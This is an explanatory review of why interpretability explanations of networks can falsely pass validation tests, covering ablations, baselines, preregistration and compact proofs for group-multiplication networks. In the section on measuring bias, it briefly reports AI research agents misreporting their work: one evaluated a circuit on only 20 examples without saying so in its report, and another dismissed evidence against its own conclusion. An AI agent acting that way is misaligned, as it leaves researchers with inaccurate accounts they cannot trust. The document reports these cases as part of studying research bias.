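A simplified network may behave like the original on familiar data and differ from it elsewhere. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer. The transformers learned to close brackets from 200,000 training sequences, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, the second layer's head has to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

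Friedman and colleagues simplified the second head's queries and keys either by keeping only the few directions in which these vectors vary most or by replacing each vector with the centre of the nearest cluster. They derived both simplifications from 1,000 training sequences. A third simplification was closer to a hand-specified rule because it put all of the head's attention on the token with the highest score.

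They then compared the original and simplified networks on new sequences. Some had the same arrangements of opening and closing brackets as the training data but different bracket types, while others had new arrangements or deeper nesting. With only four directions left, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. A researcher who tested only familiar arrangements would have concluded that four directions explain the head.

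The rule that put all attention on one token failed differently. The simplified network matched the original except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better than the original's accuracy of about 75%. Someone who trusted the rule would therefore have expected the original network to generalise better than it does.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar problem in larger models that had learned to complete Java code. Simplifying one head at a time changed the predictions more on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst case was a head that seems to be an induction head. Simplifying it left 75% of predictions for repeated words unchanged in Java and as few as 61% in the other languages. But Java code with deeper nesting than the training data showed no such gap, so unfamiliar data don't always reveal a problem.

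One reason a false explanation can pass is that networks represent some features weakly even though they need them for hard cases. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a small network had learned an easy feature and a hard one. When only two directions of its representation were kept, it still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it was at chance on the hard one until at least four were kept. A person who writes a rule after looking at an attention head's largest weights could miss a weakly represented feature in the same way.

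### Results that depend on the intervention

The conclusion can also depend on how researchers remove a component. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) studied a model of the fruit fly's motion vision whose wiring follows the fly's anatomy. The model has 604 classes of connection, few enough to measure the effect of removing each one. In larger networks, researchers often have to use quick estimates, so Dhawan checked such estimates against the measured effects.

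In the main test, Dhawan replaced each connection's signal with its average over other films. An estimate designed for this kind of replacement ranked the connections in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.872. An estimate designed for setting the signal to zero had a correlation of only 0.126 with the same measurements. Both still identified the most important connections well, scoring 0.970 and 0.933 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Someone who chose the wrong estimate could therefore still tell which connections matter, but not how much each one matters.

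Dhawan also found that averaging a signal over the same film left information about that film in the average. Similarly, a hand-specified replacement could look more accurate than it is if a researcher used averages over the test input for whatever the rule doesn't predict.

Dhawan searched for small sets of cell types that could preserve the tuning of the motion-detecting cells, and found them in 25 of 50 trained copies of the model. When Dhawan also checked six of these successes for responses of roughly normal size, only two still passed. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, advise researchers to ask first how much of an interpretation depends on the measurement, and put this problem before all their other principles.

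### How a researcher's choices favour a pass

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, and accept too easily, evidence for what one already believes. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) describes the classic demonstration, which the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triples. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who guessed "even numbers that go up by two" and proposed only triples that fit, such as 8, 10, 12, would always be told yes. Proposing 1, 2, 3 would reveal the mistake. Later researchers objected that testing examples that fit one's guess isn't necessarily a bias and can be a sensible way to start. But if a model component actually attends to the nearest noun, the false explanation that it attends to the previous token will similarly pass on every sentence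 where the previous token is also the nearest noun.

A false rule is more likely to pass at least once if researchers test it on several components. If it has a 10% chance of passing on any one head, and the heads are independent, it has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of passing on at least one of ten. A report on only the head where it passed would hide the other nine attempts. Trying many rules on one head, as with programs chosen from a shared library, similarly raises the chance that a false rule passes.

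Choosing among measures and baselines also gives a false explanation more chances to pass. The results for the copy suppression head ranged from 45% to 82% depending on the measure, and a researcher could defend any of them. Such scores tend to rise and fall together, so trying six measures adds fewer chances than testing six heads. But a researcher who looks at all six scores before choosing will usually report one of the higher ones.

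Fitting constants can make a false rule predict accurately. Suppose a neuron is active on everything except French text, but the proposed rule is that it is active only on French. If the researcher fits a scale and an offset, the scale will come out negative and the replacement will work perfectly. New test data won't reveal the error, because the fitted version does predict the neuron. The researcher could prevent this by requiring the scale to be positive, as the rule implies.

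Revising a rule after a failure is normal, and most good explanations probably need it. The bias comes from stopping as soon as the rule passes. A researcher who would look for bugs and missing cases after a score of 60% may not check whether a bug produced a score of 90%.

When a rule fails, the researcher also has to decide whether the rule or the method is at fault. Sometimes it is the method, but few people look for faults in the method after a rule passes. In the earlier invented example, 300 of 1,000 rules are true, and true rules pass 90% of the time and false ones 10%. If the researcher blames the method for half of all failures and treats those rules as if they had passed, 285 true rules and 385 false ones count as successes. The chance that a successful rule is true falls from 79% to 43%.

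One commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* argues against such excuses, because causal scrubbing tests a prediction that follows from the hypothesis, so a failure is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis being true. A pass is weaker evidence, since true predictions can also follow from false hypotheses.

There is evidence that these choices affect results. *CIRCUS* (2026) reports that different analyst settings yield different circuits, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites earlier work in which circuits changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts. *CIRCUS* counts how often each connection appears across a range of settings, which separates stable connections from those that depend on one choice. Researchers could similarly report a replacement test's score under every reasonable measure and baseline.

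### Has anyone measured the bias?

No study seems to have directly measured how much an interpretability researcher's belief in an explanation raises its chance of passing. There are only individual cases, such as the copy suppression team's admission that for a long time they had run only experiments that supported their view.

The nearest measurements come from AI systems that do research. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), two coding agents analysed the same social science data 20 times each. The experimenters then told them to choose the defensible analysis whose result was closest to the hypothesis. The share of clearly negative estimates rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The first agent's overall verdict still flipped. It planned its analysis less explicitly, so it was freer to interpret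 the same numbers differently. If people behave similarly, fixing the rule for reaching a verdict in advance may matter more than fixing every detail of the analysis.

AI agents also make the kinds of mistake that a biased researcher would. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an agent that evaluated a circuit on only the first 20 examples and didn't mention this in its report. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent working on a different subject that concluded no model could exceed 85% accuracy on its artificial data. The agent considered and dismissed the possibility that the data was unrealistically hard, even though its own earlier version of the data had given 100% accuracy.

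*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) uses AI agents to study how prior beliefs affect data analysis. A similar experiment would work for interpretability. One could give many agents the same network with a known mechanism, tell half of them a false explanation, and count how often each group's explanation passes.

### Untouched data and deliberately wrong rules

Testing on separate data protects against some of these problems, but the separation is easy to get wrong. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found an overlap between the training and test data in delphi, a software package for scoring explanations. New examples from the same source can also leave out the hard cases, as the bracket experiments show. The researcher therefore needs a second set of examples on which the rule and its plausible alternatives give different outputs.

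Trying a deliberately wrong rule shows how easily a test passes, provided that the wrong rule is built with the same procedure as the real one. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) examined a direction in a Llama model's activations that seemed to carry a cue in the prompt. Removing it had a much larger effect than removing a random direction with similar geometry. The experimenters then repeated the whole fitting procedure with scrambled labels, so that it couldn't learn anything about the cue. The resulting direction reproduced 61 to 76% of the original effect, while their standard required this figure to be reliably below 50%.

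The random direction was too weak a control because it hadn't been fitted to anything. The scrambled control was also imperfect, since it moved the model between answer options differently from the original. But its edits were about as large as the original's, so most of the effect probably came from the fitting procedure and not from the cue. The scrambled helix served the same purpose in the addition experiments.

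Controls can also overturn a researcher's suspicions. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) examines a score meant to identify the attention heads behind social bias. The researchers expected the length of the model's responses to distort the score. Correlations overwhelmingly supported this, but an intervention ruled out length as the cause. The score depended mainly on which prompt the model had received.

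### Random circuits and untrained networks

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned such comparisons into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. Two came from transformers whose weights had been compiled from known programs, and researchers had found the other four in trained models. Of those four, the induction circuit and the docstring circuit, which completes variable names in documentation, come from very small models. The other two come from GPT-2 small. One picks the right name in sentences about two people, and the other follows a given year with a later one.

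Three strict tests check whether the circuit does the task as well as the full model, whether what remains after removing the circuit is unrelated to the model's performance, and whether every connection in the circuit is needed.

| Circuit | As good as the model | Nothing left without it | No unneeded connections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
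| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Two-name sentences | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year | fail | fail | fail |

The compiled circuits passed every test, which suggests that a correct circuit can pass them. The other circuits' failures don't mean that they are worthless. In a milder test, Shi and colleagues checked whether each circuit matched the model better than at least 90% of random circuits. They drew 100 random circuits for each comparison, so a circuit had to beat about 96 of them to pass at the usual 5% level. The two GPT-2 circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's connections.

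A circuit can therefore be far better than chance and still be wrong in detail. Shi and colleagues could delete about half of the connections in the later-year circuit, and a fifth of those in the two-name circuit, with little effect on how well the circuits matched the model. A researcher who reported only the comparison with random circuits would have had no reason to look for these mistakes.

They also found a problem with using removal as a test. When they removed parts of the model by replacing activations with those from slightly altered prompts, removing either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This did not happen with zero ablation.

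An untrained network makes another useful comparison because it can't contain a learned mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats an analysis on many networks with random weights and asks how often they score as well as the trained one. If B is the number of random networks and k of them do at least as well, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, so even 20 are enough for the usual threshold of 0.05.

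Comparing a trained network with randomly initialised ones can greatly change the conclusions drawn from probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of a trained BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than chance, but their performance was not statistically distinguishable at any layer from that of probes on the same layer of 100 randomly initialised copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random networks.

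This evidence is about probes, and replacement tests need some adaptation. An untrained language model predicts text no better than chance, so a bad replacement can't raise its loss much. Researchers would have to compare the outputs directly, or apply the whole procedure to other heads in the trained model, as McDougall and colleagues did.

### Networks with a planted answer

The most direct check is to use a network whose correct explanation somebody already knows. For a public challenge of this kind, the researcher Stephen Casper trained a network to sort handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset into two classes by a secret rule, then published the network, one example image and a few hints. The network followed the rule on 95.58% of test images. The entrants didn't know the correct labels, so they couldn't adjust their explanations to match them.

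The winning explanation compares each image with the example, which is a handwritten 1. It subtracts 0.5 from each pixel of the example, multiplies the result by the matching pixel of the image, and adds up the products. Images with a total between −17,305 and −7,762 belong to class 0, and all others belong to class 1. Class 1 therefore contains images that look a lot like either the 1 or its negative. This rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of images, whereas always answering "class 1" would agree on only about 52%. Casper confirmed that the explanation was right.

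The solvers also tested how the network applied the rule. They had sorted its 200 neurons into 48 that detect the 1, 31 that detect the negative and 121 that do nothing. They replaced each neuron's activation with its activation on another image that should have the same effect, and 93 to 94% of the network's answers stayed the same.

When the solvers first set the negative-detecting neurons to zero, the network put almost every image in class 1, the opposite of what they expected. They found that these neurons' contribution is below zero when they detect nothing, so setting it to zero made them look partly active. When the solvers used each neuron's lowest value instead, accuracy fell to chance on images like the negative and hardly changed on images like the 1. The method really was at fault in this case, and the solvers could show why by measuring the neurons' normal contribution.

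Casper confirmed the labelling rule but not the explanation of the neurons, because Casper chose the labels and training produced the mechanism. The solvers also found their formula by trial and error, and it has two fitted thresholds. Compiled transformers, like the two that Shi and colleagues tested, allow a stricter check because their mechanism is known. But they may be easier to explain than trained networks, as Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani found with small networks.

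### Deciding in advance what counts as a pass

Preregistration means writing down predictions and the thresholds for passing before seeing the results. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that without a numerical threshold, a researcher can quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one. The paper also credits its thresholds with three of its most useful results, each of which began as a clear failure.

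Preregistered studies do report failures. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) named in advance the results that would refute its claims, and two of the seven applicable results occurred. It counted predictions that couldn't be tested properly as neither passed nor failed. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) labels the controls that were added later, and reports that one pattern was specific to a single dataset. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) planned a blinded experiment but didn't run it, because the model hadn't passed an earlier screening test. These examples don't prove that preregistration reduces false passes, since researchers who preregister may be more careful anyway.

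The clearest recent examples concern language models that read the weights of other networks. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the experiments of Takehi and colleagues with Claude Opus 5.5. Kundu wrote the grading rules before each experiment and included untrained networks as controls. Claude correctly called all ten of them untrained, so it didn't invent a purpose for random weights. The other results were mixed:

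| Question about the network | Correct | Most telling detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which Atari game does it play? | 14 of 20 | Never recognised Ms. Pac-Man |
| Which control task does it do? | 7 of 20 | Answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 runs |
| Which shape does it draw? | 9 of 15 | Took circles for handwritten digits |
| Which language did it learn? | 5 of 15 | Answered "English" every time |
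| Which head copies repeated text? | 15 of 15 | Sometimes named extra heads |

Claude correctly named the LunarLander network in all five attempts, but it also answered "LunarLander" for almost every other network in that experiment, so the perfect score alone would be misleading. For the Atari games, Kundu guarded against such default guesses by counting a game as recognised only if Claude named it in at least three of the five attempts on its own network and in no more than five of the 15 attempts on the other games' networks.

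Fixed rules didn't prevent mistakes in the design. To hide which task each network did, Kundu gave them all eight inputs and four outputs, which happens to be the format of LunarLander. A second version with ten inputs and five outputs matched another known benchmark, and Claude named that benchmark in 21 of 28 runs. An automatic judge of the drawings was also too lenient, accepting all 15, including a "2" and a "3", because it had to choose one of three shapes. Kundu reported these problems and left the rules unchanged after seeing the results.

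Another of Kundu's controls rearranged the hidden neurons without changing what the network does, but Kundu found that it revealed little. *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?* (Kumar and Najan, 2026) explains why. An LLM reading the weights might work out what the network computes, or it might recognise a statistic of the weights that indicates the answer. Both strategies still give the right answer after the rearrangement, because the network does the same thing as before.

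Kumar and Najan therefore changed what the network does, while preserving each layer's statistics, by swapping which hidden neurons feed which output weights. A reader that works out the computation should change its answer to match, while one that relies on statistics should repeat its old answer. This test works only if the statistics were good enough to predict the old answer. They weren't in the ordinary small networks, where one model scored 100% before and after the swap, so its score doesn't show that it would avoid a statistical shortcut that worked.

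Kumar and Najan then built networks with a planted shortcut. In the first set of 24, a program that used only the shortcut narrowly missed the pass mark for the control, scoring −0.872 when the mark was −0.90 or lower. They realised that they had set the mark badly, so they wrote a new criterion and drew 24 new networks instead of relaxing the mark for the first set. The control passed on the new networks. The language model Qwen3.8-27B then matched the changed network on 90.6% of the inputs where the answer had changed, and gave the old answer on 1.0%. A preregistered repeat with another 24 networks confirmed the result.

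## Can a mathematical proof test an explanation more strictly?

Most of the tests above run a network on a sample of inputs, so a false explanation can pass if the sample omits the inputs that would expose it. For a few small networks, researchers have instead used an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs. The clearest case is a dispute about networks trained on group multiplication, which two teams explained differently, each with supporting experiments.

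### Two explanations of one task

There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and each is called a permutation. The network receives two permutations and has to name the one that has the same effect as doing both in turn. With three cards in the order A B C, swapping the first two and then the last two gives B C A, which is the same as moving the front card to the back. Doing the swaps in the other order gives C A B, so the order matters, unlike in addition.

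Permutations form a group, meaning that combining two gives another, one of them changes nothing, and each has an inverse that undoes it. The group for five objects, S5, has 120 permutations, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible pairs of inputs. Modular addition is the same task of combining two elements, but on a simpler group.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with a single layer of ReLU neurons and concluded that they multiply matrices. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to every permutation, so that multiplying two of the matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. On this account, the network works in three steps:

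1. It looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for its two inputs.
2. Its neurons multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. It gives each possible answer c the score tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c)⁻¹), where tr adds up the entries on the diagonal.

For the right answer, the matrix in brackets is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible sum.

In Chughtai and colleagues' main S5 network, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. One uses 4×4 matrices, and the other is +1 or −1, depending on whether the permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. Removing the neurons' component for ρ(ab) in the 4×4 representation raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 from guessing evenly among the 120 answers. When they instead replaced the neurons with the entries of ρ(ab), the loss fell by 70%.

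Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) used the same design in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case of +1 and −1. They argued that each neuron checks something simpler, such as whether card 1 ends up in place 5. The first permutation moves card 1 to some place, and the second moves the card at some place to place 5. Card 1 ends up in place 5 only if these two places are the same.

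A neuron can compare the two places by assigning the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five possible places and subtracting one number from the other. If the places match, the result is zero. If the result is positive, the neuron is active and card 1 is not in place 5. A negative result also rules out place 5, but the ReLU turns it into zero, so other neurons have to supply the missing information.

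The 24 permutations that put card 1 in place 5 form a coset. To construct a coset, we start with a subgroup, which is a set of permutations that is closed under combination, and follow each of its members with the same extra permutation. Here the subgroup is the 24 permutations that leave card 1 where it is, and the extra permutation swaps places 1 and 5.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the group of permutations of six objects. For more than 99% of the neurons, sorting the permutations into the cosets of some subgroup helped predict the neuron's input, usually almost perfectly. Removing the neurons that didn't fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks.

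### Why the experiments didn't settle it

The two teams were largely looking at the same structure. The 25 statements "card i ends up in place j" make a 5×5 table of zeros and ones, and these tables are a representation of S5. Apart from a constant part, it is the 4×4 representation that Chughtai and colleagues found. Neurons that track the places of cards will therefore also look like neurons that store matrices, and removing them will do severe damage under either explanation.

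The replacement test couldn't distinguish between them either. Chughtai and colleagues inserted ρ(ab) directly, so the result doesn't show how the neurons normally compute it.

Stander and colleagues did have evidence that the matrix account failed to predict, namely the coset pattern itself. They also made several changes to the networks to test their own account. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated these changes on networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except the whole group and the one containing only zero, so a network can't use cosets to solve the task. The results still went in the same direction:

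| Change | Accuracy, S5 | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of +1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.2% |

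Stander and colleagues had emphasized that replacing ReLU with the absolute value greatly lowered the loss. Wu and colleagues found a more general reason for the drop. ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|, and in these networks the contributions from x cancel out. Using |x| alone therefore roughly doubles the output scores, which makes a network that is nearly always right more confident and so lowers its loss.

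Both explanations also had gaps. Chughtai and colleagues didn't explain how ReLU neurons could multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues didn't specify which numbers a neuron should assign to the cosets, and a bad choice would leave many wrong answers close to zero. They also left out the output bias, a constant the network adds to each score, although this bias is large in practice.

### How the neurons work together

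Wu and colleagues filled these gaps with a third explanation. They noticed that the representation's matrices rearrange a small set of vectors among themselves. For the 4×4 representation of S5, there are five evenly spaced vectors, one for each place. If y is the permutation applied first and x the one applied second, the score for an answer z is, up to a scale factor,

score(z) = −Σ bᵀρ(z)b′ × ReLU(bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′)

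The sum runs over all 25 pairs of vectors b and b′, with at least one neuron for each pair. The vector a is the same for every neuron. Its dot products with the five vectors are the numbers for the five places, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4.

Every answer puts the five cards in five places, and it loses points whenever the neuron for one of those placements is active. The right answer loses nothing because all five differences are zero. If the five numbers are different, a wrong answer has some nonzero differences, but they still add up to zero. At least one must therefore be positive, so the wrong answer always loses points.

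This also means that the points an answer loses depend only on how it differs from the right one, so all 14,400 pairs of input permutations are in effect the same problem.

The explanation also accounts for why networks learn one of S5's two representations with 4×4 matrices much more often than the other, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The more common one needs five vectors and so at least 25 neurons, while the rarer one needs ten vectors and at least 100 neurons. Across all the representations of S5, the fewer vectors a representation needs, the more often networks learn it.

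### From idealised weights to a guarantee

To test the explanation, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that takes a trained network and a description of each neuron's role. The program then proceeds as follows:

1. It builds idealised weights that follow the explanation exactly.
2. It runs the idealised network once to find its margin, the gap between the score of the right answer and the best wrong one. Because all pairs are the same problem, this margin holds for every pair.
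3. For each pair, it calculates a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones, using the differences between the two sets of weights.
4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible error. Their share is the guaranteed accuracy.

Suppose the numbers for the places are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and an answer loses one point for each unit of activity. The closest wrong answers lose two points, so the margin is 2. If each of the real network's scores can differ from the idealised one by at most 0.7, the right answer's score could fall by 0.7 and a wrong one's could rise by 0.7. The gap would narrow by at most 1.4, which is less than the margin, so the real network must be right. If the scores can differ by up to 1.2, the gap could narrow by 2.4, and the program can't guarantee that the network is right for that pair, even if it is.

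A wrong explanation can't raise the guarantee above the true accuracy, because the program checks the idealised weights against the real ones. If the explanation is false, the two sets of weights will usually differ so much that the error limit exceeds the margin.

A high guarantee alone isn't evidence for an explanation, though, because one could find the network's exact accuracy by running it on every input, without understanding how it works. The explanation has to give nearly the same result with less computation. A record of this shorter calculation is called a compact proof. *Evaluating Explanations*, a 2025 paper on what makes an explanation good, therefore treats compact proofs as a test of both accuracy and simplicity.

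### Results for 100 networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 and compared three ways of guaranteeing their accuracy:

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check every pair | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Coset explanation | 0% | not given |
| New explanation, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| New explanation, the 55 networks that fit it | 91.7% | not given |

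The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to check every pair. The speedup should be greater for larger groups, because the time to check every pair grows with the cube of the number of permutations, while the program's time grows with the square. These times don't include finding the explanation.

About half of the networks got a guarantee near 100% and the other half got zero, so the average was 50.4%. Among the failures, the researchers found 45 networks that didn't match the explanation. In some, the vector a differed between neurons, so the neurons used different numbers for the same place. These networks also had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a poor solution. In others, the neurons for some pairs of vectors were missing. The failed proofs revealed real differences between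 networks that all fitted both earlier descriptions.

Wu and colleagues also ran an ordinary replacement test, putting the idealised weights in place of the real ones in the 55 networks that fitted. The loss fell every time but, as with modular addition, a lower loss doesn't show that the substitute closely matches the original. The error limit is better evidence because it bounds how far apart the two can be.

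An automated procedure produced the program's description of each neuron. Its clustering step was fragile, so the researchers ran the procedure several times per network and kept the version with the highest guarantee. Picking the best of several attempts doesn't bias the result here, as it would in most tests, because every guarantee is valid.

Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone. For the coset explanation, the idealised networks had a positive margin, but the possible error was always larger than the margin. This doesn't refute the coset explanation, because they had to turn an informal explanation into a program, and they acknowledge that they may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions when they did so.

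They showed that a neuron fits their description exactly when it has both the matrix property and the coset property. Both teams had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had worked out how the neurons combine. The new explanation is also incomplete, especially for other mathematical groups. For the group of even permutations of five objects, 78% of the networks didn't fit it.

Later theory helps to explain where the matrix structure comes from. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that, for any finite group, training drives each neuron towards a single representation. They also proved that each neuron's matrices take the form that Wu and colleagues had observed, the product of one column and one row. The proof covers a simplified case, in which neurons square their input and the network trains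 on all pairs. It doesn't establish that the vectors form the small sets that produce cosets.

### Where compact proofs come from

Wu and colleagues took the method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). For that paper, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention head and no neurons. It gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to.

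There are nearly 17 million possible inputs. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 different proof strategies, which rely on the explanation to different degrees. These are four of them:

| Strategy | Approximate operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat most small numbers alike | 2 million | 70.2% |
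| The same, with a cruder way of combining errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy works because attention takes a weighted average. For the input 3, 9, 5, 7, it is enough to check inputs made only of 9, 7 and 3, and inputs made only of 9, 7 and 5. If the network gets all of those right, mixing the 3 and the 5 can't make it fail.

Gross and colleagues call their approach "pessimal ablation". Zero, mean and resampling ablation replace the unexplained part of a network with a fixed or typical value, while a proof has to assume the worst possible value. Assuming the worst makes the test much stricter, but small gaps in an explanation can then ruin the guarantee.

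### Why the networks are small

The worst-case error grows with every step of the calculation. Suppose that each layer of a network can at most double the error it receives, and that the explanation adds an error of 0.01 per layer. After ten layers, the total could be as high as 10.23. In practice, most of the errors would probably be unrelated and partly cancel out, but a proof can't assume this without a reason. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified the matrices within a single attention head, the limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

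A proof also needs a definition of the right answer and a known set of inputs. For S5, that set contains every possible input. For a language model, a proof could cover a fixed collection of texts, but its guarantee wouldn't extend to other texts.

Writing the proofs by hand for each task also took researchers a lot of work. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this. It uses a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the activations in many layers of a language model with one shared set of features. A general procedure turns any crosscoder into a proof about the model. The researchers tried this on a small language model that writes children's stories. They got a meaningful limit on the error for a single MLP layer, but the errors were too large for a useful guarantee about the whole model.

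Much of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total feature input to a neuron. Penalising such overlaps during training raised that share to 80%, but also increased the crosscoder's reconstruction error by about 20%. Reducing the overlaps should make proofs easier, although the features are still learned and a proof can work without anyone understanding them.

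Another line of work proves how closely a circuit matches its network across small regions of input. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for circuits in image classifiers. They joined each network to a copy in which only the circuit was active, fed both the same image, and used existing verification software to prove a limit on how far their outputs could differ. The proof covers every image within a set distance of the chosen ones. Circuits that had passed tests only on sampled images could fail when those images changed slightly. The guarantee doesn't extend beyond those regions, and it shows that the circuit is sufficient within them without showing what the circuit computes.

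### Guarantees, samples and estimates

A random sample is usually a better way to measure a network's accuracy than a proof. If a network gets all 300 pairs in a random sample right, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. This test takes almost no time and works for networks of any size. But the network could still fail on a few of the 14,400 pairs, and the sample would probably miss them. A proof that the network is 100% accurate rules this out, while a proof that it is at least 95% accurate still allows up to 720 errors.

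The guarantee is also a stricter test of an explanation than an average loss. The margin must exceed the possible error for each pair separately, so errors can't cancel out between pairs. Because the proof compares weights, it can also distinguish explanations that predict the same answers but require different weights.

These guarantees concern only whether the top answer is right. Wu and colleagues tried to extend theirs to the loss, which also depends on the network's confidence, but the limits were too loose to be meaningful.

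Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, had introduced a method for making such estimates in 2022. *Competing with sampling* describes the goal ARC adopted in 2025, which is to predict a network's outputs more accurately than random sampling can. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that ARC achieved this for wide networks with random weights, using a refined version of its 2022 method. The refined version follows an approximate probability distribution through the layers without running the network on any particular input.

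Such an estimate can be wrong, so it doesn't protect against a false explanation the way a proof does. It avoids the build-up of worst-case errors, but so far only in untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the accompanying paper, names trained networks as a key challenge and suggests the method will probably need information about how training produced the weights.
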